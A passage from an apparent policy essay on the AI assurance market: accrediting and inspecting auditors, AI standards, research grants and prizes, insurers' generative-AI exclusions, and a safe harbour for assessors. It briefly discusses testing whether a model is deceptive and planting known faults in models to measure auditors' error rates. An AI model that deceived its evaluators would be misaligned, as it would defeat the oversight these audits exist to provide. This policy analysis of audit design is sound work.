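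The contract comes to about £2.6 million a year. For comparison, in October 2026 the government promised the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million, partly to develop technical standards (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). The money should considerably improve Britain's ability to test general-purpose models, but the institute will compete with private assessors for the same small group of specialists.

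### Auditing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want to qualify people, but more would depend on their qualification. Their accreditation programme for auditors of the most capable models would have a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, plus endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity or testing for dangerous capabilities. Firms could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality controls. People without the qualification could still do limited technical work on an audit, so the rules wouldn't shut out everyone who is learning. They see graduate students and other academics as the quickest source of recruits, because many already have the technical skills and could use the income.

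A proposed overseer for AI auditors would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect company auditors. It would be a non-profit so it could pay higher salaries than a government department, but a government would approve its standards. It could inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. Several governments would appoint its board members, many of them from outside both AI and auditing, to prevent capture by one government or the industry.

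These approaches catch different failures. Suppose an audit firm wrongly reports that a hiring tool treats all groups fairly.

| Approach | A cause it would probably catch | A cause it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify individuals | The auditor didn't know to check Black women separately | The auditor knew, but the firm allowed only two days for the work |
| Certify processes | The firm calculates bias differently for each client | The firm ran the certified test correctly, on unrepresentative data |
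| Accredit firms | The firm has no second reviewer, or has a financial tie to the client | A well-run firm made a bad judgement in this one report |
| Inspect finished audits | The auditor had the evidence and ignored it | Every auditor uses the same faulty method |

Of the four, only inspection starts from a finished audit, and none of the British consortium's first-year tasks includes it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a separate auditor with the same access could repeat an audit to see whether the result holds. This would be expensive for general-purpose models. The PCAOB can learn a lot from a small sample because there are thousands of company audits. If five leading developers each had one audit a year, a 10% sample would be one audit every two years. The overseer would have to repeat most of the audits instead, at perhaps $1 million each, and this would take experts away from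 other audits.

If the second auditor disagrees with the first, the overseer also has to work out who was right. It might learn more by planting a known fault in a model and asking several firms to look for it. Medical and chemical laboratories are already checked this way, using samples whose contents are known to the people running the test. Doing the same with AI auditors would produce something close to an error rate, though a firm that found the planted fault could still miss one that nobody had thought of.

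A new overseer would need legislation, which takes time. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for regular public reports on how many audits take place, how good they are and how often auditors agree. The reports are the cheapest of their proposals and probably the one to start with, because a government that knows how many competent auditors exist is less likely to require more audits than they can do.

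### Standards that don't exist yet

An overseer or accreditation body needs standards to judge auditors against. The UK roadmap lists standards for performance testing, bias audits, risk assessment and AI cybersecurity, but calls many of them new and little used. Few documents from the main standards bodies deal directly with testing general-purpose models.

ISO, the international standards body, has made the most progress on standards for AI management, with ISO/IEC 42001 and a 2025 standard for those who certify against it. Its document on measuring bias, ISO/IEC 24027, which BSI uses, is a technical report. Assessors can follow it, but certifiers can't pass or fail anyone against it because technical reports give information and set no requirements.

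The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been writing standards for the high-risk applications covered by the EU's AI Act. They fell behind schedule, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the rules for those applications. For general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard exists. NIST, the American standards institute, published a general framework for managing AI risk in 2023 and a companion for generative AI in 2024. In January 2026 it published draft practices for running automated benchmarks on language models and reporting the results. All of this guidance is voluntary, and none of it defines the level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

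The UK government warns that certifying processes too soon risks "inferring consensus where it does not exist". Suppose a committee is writing a standard for testing whether a model can break into a network. Some members would give the model one attempt and others 100, so they settle on ten. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the model has about a 60% chance of failing all ten, but a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. The verdict therefore depends on a number the committee chose as a compromise. A buyer who sees "tested to the international standard" would reasonably assume that the experts had agreed on what makes a model safe.

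The number is also hard to change later, because developers build their procedures around it, auditors train people to use it, and a contract or law may refer to it. The experts who wanted 100 attempts may find that clients won't pay for more than the standard requires.

Very loose standards also cause problems, because a developer can look for the auditor who interprets them most leniently. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change, roughly as the PCAOB's general standard for auditors does. Committees could also standardise reporting before they standardise tests. Assessors who disagree about how many attempts are enough can still agree to publish how many they made, so readers can see where they differ.

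### Paying for research or paying for results

Better methods cost money to develop, and a firm can't count on selling a test that nobody has asked for. In 2024, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed two kinds of public funding for AI assurance technology. The government would spend £10 million from the AI Security Institute's budget on seed grants for early research, and give researchers and companies free use of public computing resources. It would spend another £50 million on payments that depend on results.

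A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether the idea will succeed. This suits universities and small firms, which can't wait years to be paid. At £250,000 each, £10 million would support 40 projects, and the government would lose its money on those that failed. Britain has tried such grants on a small scale with the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which shared just over £500,000 among four teams working on bias in health care, finance, recruitment and higher education. The teams finished in March 2025 and their work is public.

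A prize goes only to the team that reaches a stated goal. A company that thinks it has a 20% chance of winning £10 million could sensibly spend up to £2 million trying, because that is what the prize is worth to it on average. Five such companies might together spend £10 million of their own money, and the government would pay nothing if they all failed. But a small firm needs an investor to cover its costs until the prize is awarded, and may not find one.

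Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways include two other arrangements in the £50 million. Milestone payments release money as a project reaches agreed points, which helps firms that are short of cash. In an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a product that meets a specification, so the winner gets a customer as well as prize money. They also want private donors to contribute, for example by giving £500,000 towards a £1 million prize, and they want a study of which arrangement suits which technology.

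Their example is a £10 million prize for techniques that let a developer prove something about a model, such as that its training data contains no sensitive information, without showing anyone the data. This suits a prize because judges can specify the claim to be proved, the size of the model and a limit on computation, then check whether an entry works. A prize for "the best test of whether a model is deceptive" would be much harder to judge, because the judges would need to know which models really are deceptive, and if they could find that out reliably they wouldn't need the prize. They could use models with planted faults, but teams might learn to find only planted faults.

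For the hardest problems in testing general-purpose models, grants are the better choice for now, with prizes for the parts that somebody can specify. Neither directly produces more assessors. A new tool may let ten people do the work of twenty, but someone still has to decide what to test and interpret the result. Paid placements for academics on real audits would address the shortage of assessors more directly.

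### What insurers exclude

Insurers have more reason than most to care whether an assessment is accurate, because they pay when things go wrong. If an insurer took $60,000 off a company's yearly premium in return for a $50,000 test, the company would buy the test even if no law required it. Insurers have used discounts like this, and conditions on coverage, to encourage customers to install sprinklers and burglar alarms.

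In 2026, many American insurers have been moving towards excluding AI from their cover. Business insurance used to cover AI losses by default because the policies didn't mention them, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies and is unrelated to the ISO that writes technical standards, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*). The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. A builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim if the estimate contributed to it.

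By the end of July, insurers had filed these exclusions 4,078 times across 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 of the filings were in force, according to a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A filing lets an insurer use the exclusion, but it doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies. Most insurers' wording still doesn't mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*), so many companies won't know whether they are covered until they make a claim.

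When insurers excluded hacking from general policies, companies could buy separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no equivalent for generative AI among "admitted" products, which come from insurers that a state licenses and whose policies it regulates. Some specialist cover does exist. The AI Underwriting Company, two of whose staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own standard. This is the clearest case of an insurer asking for a particular audit. In an article that Wired-GOV republished, techUK says insurers are "factoring assurance practices into coverage decisions", but it names no audit that they require.

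Ordinary security checks may not help them much. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026). Kenneally has a commercial interest in the figure, but it is plausible that a firewall would do little to stop a chatbot from giving customers wrong advice.

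### Why AI is hard to price

An insurer starts with the average yearly loss.

average loss per policy = chance of a claim × average cost of a claim

Suppose an insurer has covered 100 companies for a year and paid one claim of $1 million. Its best estimate is a 1% chance of a claim, so each policy should cost $10,000 plus expenses and profit. But the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 0.025% to 5.4%. Even if every claim cost $1 million, the right price before expenses and profit could be anywhere from $250 to $54,000. Car insurers avoid this problem because they have millions of past claims, while AI insurers have few, and those may concern models that nobody uses any more.

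Many companies also depend on the same few models, so their losses can happen at the same time. If 10,000 policyholders each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and the actual total will rarely differ from that by more than $20 million. If instead there is a 1% chance each year that one fault hits all 10,000 at once, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer must pay $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. Lyons gives a smaller example, in which a badly calibrated camera system on a production line approves a whole batch of defective goods, and that one error leads to thousands of identical claims.

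An audit could partly make up for the missing history, but the insurer would first have to know that audited companies have fewer losses. If audits cut the yearly chance of a claim from 2% to 1%, the insurer would need about 2,300 audited companies and as many unaudited ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No insurer could do that with a handful of leading developers. It might be possible within a few years for hiring tools or customer-service chatbots, if insurers required the same kind of audit and pooled their claims. They would then have a record of how often products that passed an audit went on to fail, which assurance now lacks.

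Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to help more with the everyday risks of using AI than with the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most capable models. They want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require leading developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. Either decision would help, because a company that knows it isn't covered has its own reason to pay for a test.

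### When the assessor is sued

Liability can drive good assessors away from the work where they are most useful. An auditor might earn $600,000 for examining a leading model and then face a claim for hundreds of millions after an accident. The developer could also sue over a critical report that caused its share price to fall. A small firm that couldn't survive either lawsuit might sensibly stick to low-risk products.

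Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", a legal protection for assessors who act in good faith, follow established practice and responsibly disclose what they find. It would also stop developers from closing the accounts of researchers who test their models within agreed rules. Developers could promise much of this in their contracts now, as software companies already do for people who report security flaws.

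Legal protection for auditors needs limits, because an auditor who can never lose a lawsuit has less reason to be careful. If the law protected the auditor and a developer could also escape liability by pointing to a clean audit, the people harmed would have no one to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore oppose giving developers a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit. One workable compromise would be to cap an honest auditor's liability at some multiple of the fee, remove the cap for fraud or gross carelessness, and leave the developer responsible for the rest.
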